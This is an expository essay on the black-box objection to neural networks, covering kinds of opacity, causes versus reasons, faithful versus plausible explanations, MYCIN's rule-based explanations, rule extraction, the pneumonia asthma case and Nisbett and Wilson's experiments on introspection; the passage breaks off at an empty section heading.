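# The black-box objection to neural networks: whether a model's outputs can be explained without access to its reasons

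## The objection and what counts as a reason

The black-box objection is a long-standing criticism of artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence. A neural network learns from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph, loan application or typed question, into an output, such as a label, refusal or answer. Critics complain that it gives no reason for its output, whereas anyone can ask a doctor or loan officer "why?" and get a reply. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, the philosophers Doboszewski and Elder (2026) likewise write that an observer can see what goes into such a model and what comes out, but not why one leads to the other.

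Spelled out as an argument, the objection has three premises:

1. A neural network yields outputs without reasons.
2. People can report their reasons, because they have introspective access to them: a way of learning about their own minds that outsiders do not have.
3. Trust and accountability require reasons.

These claims seem to imply that people should not rely on a network's decision as they would on a person's, and that nobody can properly answer for it. These conclusions rest mostly on the claims that networks lack reasons and that trust requires them. The claim about introspection keeps the argument from applying to people as well. If loan officers had no better access to their own reasons than a bank has to its network's, the same objection would apply to both.

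### What rejecting a premise involves

Anyone who rejects the premise that trust requires reasons has to name another basis for trust, usually a record of being right. Doboszewski and Elder defend this basis for the Event Horizon Telescope, the worldwide array of radio telescopes that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow. The array's data are so sparse that very different images fit them. The analysis is also slow, though machine learning could speed it up. The image published in 2019 came from observations made in 2017, and one published in 2025 came from observations made in 2021. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers may rely on a network they do not understand so long as other methods check its results independently, and that in such settings they have little need for a more explainable one. Their argument draws on computational reliabilism, the view that researchers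 may believe a program's results if the process behind them yields trustworthy results most of the time, which is similar to how scientists have long trusted microscopes.

The condition about independent checks is hard to meet. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, Doboszewski and Elder find that astronomers do not fully understand their simulations of the surrounding plasma, which limits what they can safely do with a network that depends on those simulations. A track record is also a much better basis for trust than for accountability. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that its system is right nineteen times in twenty, she still does not know whether it was wrong in her case, or what she could dispute.

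The premise about introspection could be false in two ways. People might often be wrong about their reasons, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued from experiments in 1977. Or people might usually be right, but only by inferring their reasons, as an observer would, from what they did and what generally moves people. Either way, they would lack the special access to their reasons that the premise gives them. A contributor to the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) argues along these general lines that a process is opaque when the person responsible cannot examine its steps in time, often because doing so would not be worth the effort. In that sense, human minds are often opaque to one another and sometimes to themselves. Accepting this account would put people and networks in the same difficulty, though it would not give networks any reasons. Anyone who still held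 that trust requires reasons would have to explain why people trust one another as much as they do.

Critics who say that neural networks lack reasons can mean different things, so their claim needs clarifying before it can be rejected. They may mean that the owner keeps the network's workings secret, that the workings are open but nobody can understand them, or that nothing in the workings counts as a reason, however well we understand them.

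### Weights, activations and language models

A neural network is a large mathematical function made up of many small ones, called neurons or units. Stein and Raidl (2026) give the standard definition in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function, which acts as a kind of threshold. Each weight belongs to one connection and sets how much of one unit's output reaches the next. The units are arranged in layers, and those between input and output are called "hidden", although they can be inspected.

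An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces while the network processes one input. The weights stay the same after training, but the network computes new activations for each input. If a bank's network refuses one applicant and accepts another, it used the same weights for both, and the results differ because the two applications produced different activations.

Engineers set a neural network's weights by training it rather than writing them by hand. They choose the number of units and how they connect, give the weights initial values, and feed in examples with known answers. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from those answers, and a learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, changes the weights little by little to reduce the loss. The engineers then test the network on examples that weren't used in training, and generally put it to use if it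 does well. Nobody has to know what an individual weight is for at any point in this procedure.

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text. A program selects one fragment, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. When a user asks the model why it gave an answer, the same procedure generates the explanation, which may or may not be connected to what produced the earlier answer.

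### Two ways of being a black box

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote in 1976 that programs are not black boxes, since people designed them and "we can open them up and look inside". Sudmann, in *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the remark as the epigraph to an essay on deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. People can still open up these networks, but they designed only the arrangement of units and the training procedure, and the learning algorithm set the weights. Someone can read every weight in a network and still have very little idea why it rejected a loan application.

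"Black box" can thus mean either a system whose workings are hidden or one whose workings are visible but unintelligible. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, distinguished three sources of opacity, which Doboszewski and Elder list as scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. Secrecy keeps a system hidden. Technical illiteracy prevents non-specialists from understanding a system they can see, while scale and complexity prevent even specialists from understanding it.

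These sources can occur separately. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who classes it as a black box because it is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complicated to understand. A language model with published weights is the reverse case, since anyone can download it but doing so explains almost nothing. A court order requiring disclosure could solve the problem with COMPAS, but it would not help with the language model, whose weights are already public.

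*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks the knowledge. Under "shallow" opacity, the affected person does not know how a system reached its output, but the institution that runs it could find out. Under "standard" opacity, the experts do not know either. "Deep" opacity covers things that experts cannot possibly know. Müller's example is whether an anonymous dataset will stay anonymous, because nobody can foresee what future methods will extract from it or which other datasets someone will combine it with. That is a serious privacy worry, but it has less to do with why a network gave a particular output. Shallow and standard opacity are the relevant kinds for that question, and people who argue about "the black box" often have different ones in mind.

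Müller also quotes the definition that much of this literature starts from. The philosopher Paul Humphreys wrote in 2009 that a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". By this definition, a network is opaque only to particular people at particular times, and research may change that.

Experts with complete access to a neural network may still not know how it learns or what it has learned, two kinds of ignorance that the philosopher Florian Boge distinguished in 2022. For example, a physicist might train a network to pick out the particle collisions in which a new particle appeared. She may know the full training procedure but not which physical quantity the trained network relies on. She might also find out that it relies on a particular mass without being able to explain how training led to that.

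Stein and Raidl concentrate on how networks learn. Even designers who can record the whole process, they note, keep finding phenomena they cannot readily explain. One is "grokking", where a network abruptly starts to do well on new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. They trace the difficulty to three features of training: its sensitivity to the initial weights, the feedback in gradient descent, and its sensitivity to the training data. Since removing these would change how networks learn, they conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. This is a reasonable argument about training, but it does not establish that a finished network must stay unintelligible, since a mechanic can understand an engine without knowing the history of the factory that made it. Stein and Raidl do expect that insight into training would also help people understand the finished network.

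A rejected applicant wants to know why a particular input led to a particular output, which is a narrower question than either of Boge's topics. Anders Søgaard calls ignorance on this point inference-opacity, a term Doboszewski and Elder also record.

### Causes, reasons and justifications

Suppose researchers could follow every step from the application to the refusal. They would then know what caused the refusal. Whether they would also know the reason for it is a separate question, which philosophers have long discussed in the human case.

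The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference between normative and motivating reasons with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, or justification. If the minister introduced it for the sake of children's health, that is also her motivating reason, the one that guided her. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband owns a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The justification would be just as good, but it would have played no part in her decision. Someone who had only the text of the law and the minister's speech about obesity could not tell the two ministers apart.

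Some causes are not reasons of either kind. The philosopher Sandis describes a shopper who is drawn into a bakery by the smell of fresh bread. The smell helps explain why she went in and bought a loaf, but it is not her reason for buying it. Sandis holds that this is true even if she is aware of the smell's effect on her.

Donald Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" argued that someone may have a reason to do something, and do it, without acting for that reason. This raises the question of what else connects an action to the reason behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with someone who vacuums early in the morning. She has no time to do it later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She knows both facts and regards both as reasons, but she may act on only one of them. If she tells her family that she was short of time, she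 has named a real consideration that she had in mind and that supports what she did, but it may not be why she vacuumed.

Davidson's solution was that the reason she acted on is the one that caused the action. According to the chapter *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. They would have denied that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose" explains the kneeling by citing the decision as a cause. The chapter credits Davidson with most of the work of overturning that consensus, so thoroughly that philosophers now often consider the causal view obviously true.

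Davidson identified a reason with a pair of mental states, a desire and a belief. Most philosophers now reject that view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In Shakespeare's play, for example, Othello kills Desdemona because, as he sees it, she has been unfaithful. His reason concerns her conduct, about which he is mistaken, and his own beliefs do not figure in his deliberations. The same distinction applies to neural networks. Someone who finds an activation that causes a loan refusal has found, at best, the counterpart of Othello's belief. To state a reason, they must also establish what the activation represents, for instance that the applicant's income is low.

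On a stricter view, even that would fall short. Many philosophers hold that to act for a reason, an agent must see something to be said for the action. The encyclopedia adapts a case from Warren Quinn, in which a man turns on a radio out of a brute disposition, without seeing any point in it. He seems not to be acting for a reason. A critic can say that a network is always in this man's position, because its outputs have causes but it takes nothing to favour one output over another. This is probably the most resilient version of the claim that networks lack reasons, because no discovery about which activation caused which output would refute it. However, it has little to do with black boxes, since it would apply equally to a network that everyone understood completely. The version that experiments can test uses a less demanding notion of a reason, as a consideration that actually moved a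 person or system to a decision rather than one that would merely justify it.

In Müller's view, someone whose bank has declined her credit card application wants a justification, not just a causal story. He adds that nobody yet expects an AI system to explain its own reasoning, which would take more moral autonomy than people attribute to such systems. The practical aim, he says, is to let the humans who use a system justify the decisions they base on it. They owe more justification when the stakes are higher, and the most in places like courtrooms and safety-critical work.

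Müller is surely right about what the applicant wants, but a justification alone would not give it to her. Suppose she has heavy debts, which would justify a refusal, and lives in a district where earlier borrowers often defaulted. Suppose also that the network's output depended on the district, and that it would have refused her even if she had no debts. An employee who writes "declined because of existing debts" has then given a consideration that is true and relevant but had no influence on the result. This is Davidson's gap again, as in the case of the early riser. Müller's own examples of what can go wrong, such as a criterion that disadvantages foreigners, are also worries about what influenced the decision, which a good justification can hide.

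Researchers on explainable AI call an explanation plausible if it sounds right to the listener, and faithful if it correctly states what produced the output. The employee's letter is plausible but unfaithful. The applicant could show this if the bank let her resubmit the form with the debts removed, because the bank would still refuse her. This test is a simple intervention, which changes one thing and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies it should.

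### Two networks with the same outputs

Changing the input is not always enough, and two very small networks show why. Both compute exclusive-or. They take two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and output 1 when exactly one input is 1. Each network has two hidden units and one output unit, and every unit is either on (1) or off (0).

In network A, the first hidden unit computes "x OR y" and the second computes "x AND y". Both add x and y with weights of 1, but the first turns on when the sum exceeds 0.5 and the second when it exceeds 1.5. The output unit gives the first hidden unit a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, and turns on when their weighted sum exceeds 0.5, so it is on when the first hidden unit is on and the second is off.

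In network B, the first hidden unit computes "x and not y", with a weight of 1 on x and −1 on y. The second computes "y and not x", with those weights reversed. The output unit adds the two hidden units' outputs, each with a weight of 1. All three units have a threshold of 0.5, so the output is on when either hidden unit is on.

| Input (x, y) | Hidden units in A | Hidden units in B | Output of A and of B | A, second unit held at 0 | B, second unit held at 0 |
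|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two networks agree on all four possible inputs, but they output 0 on (1, 1) for different reasons. In A, the inputs sum to 2, which turns on both hidden units, and the second, which turns on only when both inputs are on, cancels the first. In B, the weights of 1 and −1 make both sums 0, so neither hidden unit detects the pattern it responds to, and the output unit receives nothing. The same justification is correct for both outputs, since the inputs match and exclusive-or is 0 when the inputs match, but it doesn't explain how either network arrived at its output.

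An explanation of network B that described how network A works would fit every output B can give. It would be plausible but false, and no one could show it was false from a record of inputs and outputs. Feature attribution scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. If it used only that record, it would have to give both networks identical scores.

Intervening inside the networks does distinguish A from B. If we feed in (1, 1) and hold the second hidden unit at 0, A's output changes to 1 because nothing now cancels the first unit. B's output stays at 0 because its second unit was already at 0. If the explanation of A were also true of B, B's output would have changed too.

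The choice of intervention matters, because a researcher who only held the first hidden unit at 0 on the same input would see both outputs stay at 0 and wrongly conclude that the two networks work alike. The example is also far easier than any real case, because each hidden unit comes with a description of what it computes. In a trained network, someone has to propose these descriptions before anyone can test them, and there may be billions of weights to describe.

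Training would not reveal the difference either. If engineers trained two networks of this size on exclusive-or, using smooth thresholds so that gradient descent can work, one set of initial weights could lead to something like A and another to something like B. This is a small example of the sensitivity to initial weights that Stein and Raidl describe. Both networks would get every answer right, so the engineers would have no reason to look further based on the scores.

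## 1956 to 1999: Tests from outside, expert systems and early neural networks

### What an experimenter can learn from a sealed box

The problem of the black box comes from electrical engineering. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described an engineer who receives a sealed box with terminals for input and output. The engineer can apply any voltage or shock to the input and observe the output, and has to work out what he can about the contents. Sometimes the box was real, as when a secret bomb-sight broke down and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth repairing. Ashby thought a doctor testing the speech of a brain-damaged patient was in much the same position.

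His method was to record the state of the input and the output at each moment, and then sort the record. In his worked example the box has two input settings, α and β, and four output states, f, g, h and j. From a record of 17 moments he compiled this table of what each state led to:

| Input setting | From f | From g | From h | From j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | not observed | h | f |

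The box did the same thing whenever it was in the same state with the same input, so no cell has two different entries and the experimenter can use the table to predict the box's behaviour. If the box had behaved inconsistently, Ashby would have looked for a variable he had left out, like a chemist whose results become predictable once he allows for traces of chloride. Ashby could not fill the empty cell, because the box was in state g only at the start and no input setting returns it to that state.

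Ashby concluded that everything an experimenter can learn from the box is a rearrangement of this record, and that the record does not determine the wiring. He cited Claude Shannon's result that indefinitely many relay networks can produce any given behaviour. He also described a heavy wheel, driven through a spring and slowed by liquid, and an electrical circuit that nobody could tell apart from it by their inputs and outputs, even with infinitely many tests. The two exclusive-or networks are a very small example of the same thing.

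Also in 1956, the mathematician Edward F. Moore proved that a finite record of a machine's responses may not even determine its behaviour. His paper, *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, deals with machines that have a finite number of internal states, and so limited memory. For any finite experiment on such a machine, some other machine that behaves differently would have given the same results.

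If an experiment lasts 1,000 steps, someone could build a second machine that copies the first, counts its own steps, and does something different at step 1,001. A longer experiment would expose this machine, but not one that changes its behavior even later. Running different experiments on many identical copies doesn't help either, because the second machine could be built to change only after the longest experiment ends.

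Moore's theorem shows that finite testing alone cannot prove that a machine will always behave as it has so far. But the rival machine needs extra internal states to count, so an experimenter who already knows a limit on the number of states can, under certain conditions, identify the tested machine's behaviour. The experiment may be extremely long. The theorem also does not stop anyone from predicting well within the range they have tested, as Ashby could for seven of his eight cells, or limit what someone could learn by opening the box.

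The theorem does not apply to a network without memory, since someone could in principle try every input once. Testing exclusive-or this way takes four trials. A network that takes 46 yes-or-no answers as input has about 70 trillion possible inputs, so in practice its testers also have only a partial record.

### Programs that could recite their rules

Medical programs faced demands for reasons before neural networks were in common use. In 1973 Anthony Gorry reviewed his group's experience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a program that gave advice on acute kidney failure. It used decision analysis, which weighs the probabilities and values of possible outcomes. The program made good decisions, but Gorry argued that such a program had to explain its actions in terms a physician could understand if experts were to use and improve it directly.

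His essay greatly influenced the Stanford University team that was building MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, as the team recalls in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. MYCIN was an expert system, which stored specialists' knowledge as explicit if-then rules. Its explanations began with a debugging command, added by Edward Shortliffe, that displayed the rule in use as LISP code. The group realised that doctors would find the same rule useful in English, and Randall Davis then expanded the command into two, WHY and HOW. Almost ten years after Gorry's essay, a survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were their most important requirement for such a program.

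*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked for rules that could settle the goal, and if a rule depended on something unknown, finding that out became a new goal. It asked the doctor when it needed a fact from them, and it recorded each goal and each rule it tried in a "history tree".

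In one consultation MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. The program replied that the answer would help to determine the organism's category. It listed three facts it had established, about the organism's staining, shape and use of oxygen, and then gave the rule it was trying, which said that if those facts held and the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence", rated 0.8, that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae family. Typing WHY again moved up the reasoning tree, to why the program needed the category. Typing HOW moved down it, to the rule behind an established fact or to a reminder that the doctor had supplied the fact.

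An invented loan program with only two rules shows what kind of explanation this is:

- Rule 1: if monthly debt payments are more than 40% of monthly income, the debt burden is high.
- Rule 2: if the debt burden is high and the applicant has no guarantor, refuse the loan.

Suppose an applicant earns $2,000 a month and pays $900 of it towards debts. The program goes through these steps:

1. It has to decide whether to refuse, so it retrieves Rule 2, which depends on the debt burden.
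2. It retrieves Rule 1, calculates that the payments are 45% of income, and records that the debt burden is high by Rule 1.
3. It asks the bank employee whether there is a guarantor. If the employee types WHY, it prints Rule 2 and marks the condition about debt as already established.
4. The employee answers no, and the program refuses the loan. If the employee now types HOW, it prints Rule 2, and a further HOW brings up Rule 1 and the figure of 45%.

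This explanation is faithful by construction because the program records the rules as it executes them and then prints that record. Anyone can check the explanation by changing an input. If the payments fall to $700, or 35% of income, Rule 1 no longer applies and the refusal disappears, as expected. The program also could not have refused the applicant because of her district and then cited her debts, since the district would have had to appear in a rule.

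The guarantee covered MYCIN's rules but not the rest of the program, which included an interpreter that determined which rules to try and when. The programmers wrote their own understanding of the interpreter into the explanation routines, which did not read the interpreter's code. Someone who changed one without updating the other could therefore have made the explanations false. Scott and colleagues required only that the program use knowledge similar to a doctor's to reach similar answers. They did not intend the rules to describe how a doctor thinks.

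### Clancey's criticism

William Clancey found a different weakness when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, that the drug binds to minerals in growing bones and teeth and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN contained none of this information, so a student who kept asking why would get no explanation beyond the rule itself.

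MYCIN could therefore report what had influenced its advice but not what justified it. The bank employee's letter had the opposite fault, since it cited debts that had made no difference.

MYCIN's rules did not explain the order of its questions. The program tried rules in the order they had been entered, so it could ask about alcoholism before steroids just because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first. A student might easily have mistaken this for a medical strategy. The order of the conditions within a rule sometimes did reflect a doctor's strategy, but the rule did not state that strategy.

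When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that Clancey concluded they were not reporting steps they had consciously followed. He thought experts skip the intermediate steps because these stay the same from one patient to the next. The observation was informal and he gives no count, but it suggests that experts cannot always give the reasons a program lacks.

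Even an explanation that people find plausible and satisfying may not be faithful to the process it describes. Medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by imagining that the bacteria eat the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this account, though Clancey notes that it is still a useful memory aid.

Clancey's remedy was to add the missing knowledge. He describes a program that restated the findings in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site and multiplies there. This helps, but the explanation has no natural stopping point, because each causal step can be broken down into smaller ones. Explaining the tetracycline rule this way soon leads to the theory of chemical bonding. How far to go depends on what the listener already knows. By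 1993 Clancey claimed less for such additions, writing in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that people would now call them "post-hoc design rationales", which help later readers interpret why someone wrote a rule but do not prove that the rule is correct.

### What neural networks lost

A printout of a neural network's weights and activations is as faithful as MYCIN's trace, but hardly anyone could use it. MYCIN's rules were all built from a library of 60 basic functions, each of which had an English template with blanks to fill in. Training a network produces no such templates, and the black-box objection to neural networks is largely a complaint about this missing translation. A doctor cannot use the explanation that unit 17 produced 0.83 because its weighted inputs added up to 1.6, even if it is true.

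Some units do have a recognisable meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, traces this finding to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network could learn units that encode interpretable features of concepts. But Hinton and others also described that year how a network can spread one concept across many units, in which case a template for each unit would not be enough.

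*Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (Scientific American, 2016) recounts how Dean Pomerleau, then a robotics graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, encountered the problem in 1991 while teaching a neural network to steer a Humvee. He would drive for a few minutes while the network learned to match his steering to the view from a camera, and then let it drive. This went well until the Humvee came to a bridge and suddenly swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel.

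Pomerleau had nothing comparable to WHY, so he went back to the laboratory and tested how the network responded to many different images. He found that it used the grass at the roadside to judge the direction of the road. The bridge confused the network because it looked different. Pomerleau describes this work as opening the black box, but these were tests of Ashby's kind, in which he varied the inputs and watched the outputs. They still gave an explanation that someone could prove wrong. If it was right, removing the grass from a picture of an ordinary road should have disturbed the steering in much the same way. The tests did not show which activations carried the information about grass, and Pomerleau knew to look for a problem only after a near-accident.

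### Turning networks back into rules

Other researchers tried to recover the kind of explanation that MYCIN had given, by converting a trained network into if-then rules or some other readable form. This work became known as rule extraction.

One approach is to rewrite each unit as a rule. In the first exclusive-or network, for example, the second hidden unit becomes "if both inputs are on". Combining the rules for every unit gives a set of rules for the whole network. The work grows quickly with the number of inputs, however, because a unit with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million input combinations.

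C. Lee Giles and colleagues developed another method in 1992 for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and use their activations as a memory of what came before. They trained these networks to tell whether strings of 0s and 1s obeyed a simple grammar. An example of such a task is to accept a string only if it contains an even number of 1s. To extract a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and transitions, a researcher proceeds roughly as follows:

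1. Run the network on many strings and record its activations after each symbol.
2. Divide the range of each unit's activation into a few intervals, so that every set of activations falls into one of a limited number of cells, and treat each cell as a state.
3. Record which state follows when the network reads a 0 or a 1.
4. Merge the states that make no difference to the answer.

For the even-number task, a successful extraction produces two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and each 1 switches the network from one to the other. The result is a table like Ashby's, but with states that are internal to the network. If the same state and symbol sometimes lead to different next states, the researcher has probably divided the activations too coarsely.

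Giles and colleagues found that some of the extracted automata classified new strings better than the networks they came from. Such an automaton helps someone who wants to know the grammar, but it can mislead someone who wants to know why the network gave an answer, because it does not describe the network in cases where the automaton is right and the network is wrong. Christian Omlin and Giles reported in 1996 that they could extract several different automata from a single network, all consistent with its training examples, and proposed a rule of thumb for choosing among them.

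In 1995 Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle published a survey of rule extraction that distinguished accuracy from fidelity. Accuracy measures how often the extracted rules are right about new cases, and fidelity measures how well they reproduce the network's behaviour, including its mistakes. The survey also distinguished methods that analyse individual units from methods that use only the network's outputs.

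TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik introduced at about the same time, uses only the network's answers. It builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input that ends in a classification. At each branch, it chooses the question that best separates the cases the network classifies differently. If too few training examples reach a branch, TREPAN generates new ones and runs the network on them. Craven and Shavlik measured the tree's fidelity to the network as the percentage of test examples on which the two agreed.

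This score has two serious weaknesses. First, if a bank's network accepts 950 of 1,000 new applicants, the rule "accept everyone" agrees with it 95% of the time but explains none of the refusals. Second, the score depends only on outputs, so an account of one exclusive-or network would score 100% on the other. High fidelity is therefore good evidence that a set of rules will predict the network's outputs on similar inputs, but much weaker evidence that the rules describe how the network reaches them.

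### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Its neural network became the standard example of a good model that people were afraid to use. The usual account is broadly correct, but it overstates how much better the network was than the alternatives and how direct the evidence against it was.

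Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the networks were the most accurate models in the project. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up a weighted score for each fact about the patient. On another, the network led by only about 0.02.

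That second dataset covered 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, each described by 46 variables. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used 9,847 of these patients to build eight models and the other 4,352 to test them. They wanted to know how many of the patients each model expected to survive had died, since a hospital might have sent those patients home. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, all eight had error rates below 1.5%. Across the whole range they examined, the models' error rates were within 1% of one another. If they mean percentage points, one model could still have made several times as many errors as another, but these results don't show a clear advantage for the neural network.

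One of the other methods in the project learned readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls taking this rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals probably admitted patients with a history of asthma at once, possibly straight to intensive care. By 2015 Caruana and colleagues were stating this explanation as fact and adding that the care was effective enough to bring these patients' risk below average.

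The rule was therefore a reasonable prediction about patients who received the usual care. Using it to decide who should get that care would have been dangerous, because a hospital might have sent people with asthma home.

The team inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern because the rule learner had picked it up from the data, but nobody had found it in the network. The inference was probably right, but they could have checked it from outside by changing "asthma" from yes to no for each patient with asthma and seeing whether the predicted risk rose. They also knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthma variable. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, and they were willing to use that model because they could change its weight on asthma.

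According to Caruana and colleagues, the team rejected the network because they did not know what else might be wrong with it. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received especially aggressive treatment, so the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. A tester who thinks of such a pattern can check for it, but 46 variables form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three, and the tester has to guess which of them matter. The rule learner had listed its patterns, including the one about asthma, without anyone asking about it.

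In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a model designed to be readable. It calculates a patient's risk score as

score = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where each fⱼ is a curve for one variable and each fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for a pair. A standard function then converts the score into a probability. There were 46 curves and 10 pairs, so a doctor could look through the entire model. The curve for age, for example, adds about −0.25 to the score of a patient under 50 and about 0.35 at the age of 85 or over.

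The readable model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Caruana and colleagues did not include a new neural network in this comparison, but the readable model's lead over logistic regression was about the same as the old network's had been. This suggests that on these data, using a readable model meant giving up little or no accuracy. Cynthia Rudin later argued more generally for using such models in high-stakes decisions.

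The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but in this model the doctors could see the term and either delete it or redraw it so that asthma raised the score. The explanation is faithful by construction, as MYCIN's was, because the displayed terms are the calculation. Editing a term changes the score by exactly the amount shown.

The model shares MYCIN's limitation, because its curves do not include the medical reasons for their shapes. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but they could not tell from the model. They proposed investigating further before removing or editing the two terms.

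## 1977 to 2025: Experiments on whether people know their own reasons

The doctors on the pneumonia project readily explained why asthma might seem to lower the risk of death, whereas the physicians Clancey questioned often could not justify rules they followed. Nobody compared either group's accounts with what had actually influenced their decisions, so neither episode settles whether doctors know their own reasons. The black-box objection rests on the assumption that people do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed the evidence against this assumption, added their own experiments, and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. Most later work on the question responds to their paper.

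Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, and that they know their feelings and plans better than an observer does. They doubted that people can observe how one thing in the mind leads to another. If you ask someone for his mother's maiden name, he answers at once, but if you ask how he retrieved it, he can only say that it came to him. Nisbett and Wilson thought that judging a job applicant or choosing a product is much the same, except that people then give an explanation.

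### Cords, stockings and word pairs

Their oldest evidence was an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found some solutions, such as lengthening a cord with an extension lead, and after each one Maier asked for another. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging like a pendulum, and catch it while holding the other. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. The person typically found the pendulum solution within 45 seconds.

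When Maier asked how the idea had come to them, people gave answers like "It just dawned on me". A psychology professor described an image of monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, and even they may not have been remembering its effect. Maier first gave some people a hint he had established was useless, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said this hint had helped and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

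Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study was partly an accident. They laid out clothing in shops, told passers-by that they were running a consumer survey, and tried to influence people's judgements through the smell of the garments. That failed, but they noticed that the position of the garments affected the judgements. In one display, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had made a difference when asked directly.

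In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to influence a later task. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the average frequency of the target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never cited them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters suggested that the pairs had influenced them, about a third agreed that this was probable. But these answers bore little relation to the real effects. For one target word, nobody reported an influence, and for another, about 2.4 times as many students reported an influence as the pairs had probably affected.

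People also reported influences that did not exist. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating. Other students watched the film out of focus, which had no detectable effect either, and most of them correctly said so. Nisbett and Wilson call these students' reports the only reasonably accurate set in their series.

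Nisbett and Wilson said they deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also admitted that they chose badly, since most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many of the things they expected to have no effect did influence people. Whether or not they chose well, the high error rate in these studies doesn't estimate how often people are wrong about their reasons in daily life.

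### Why the comparison with observers matters

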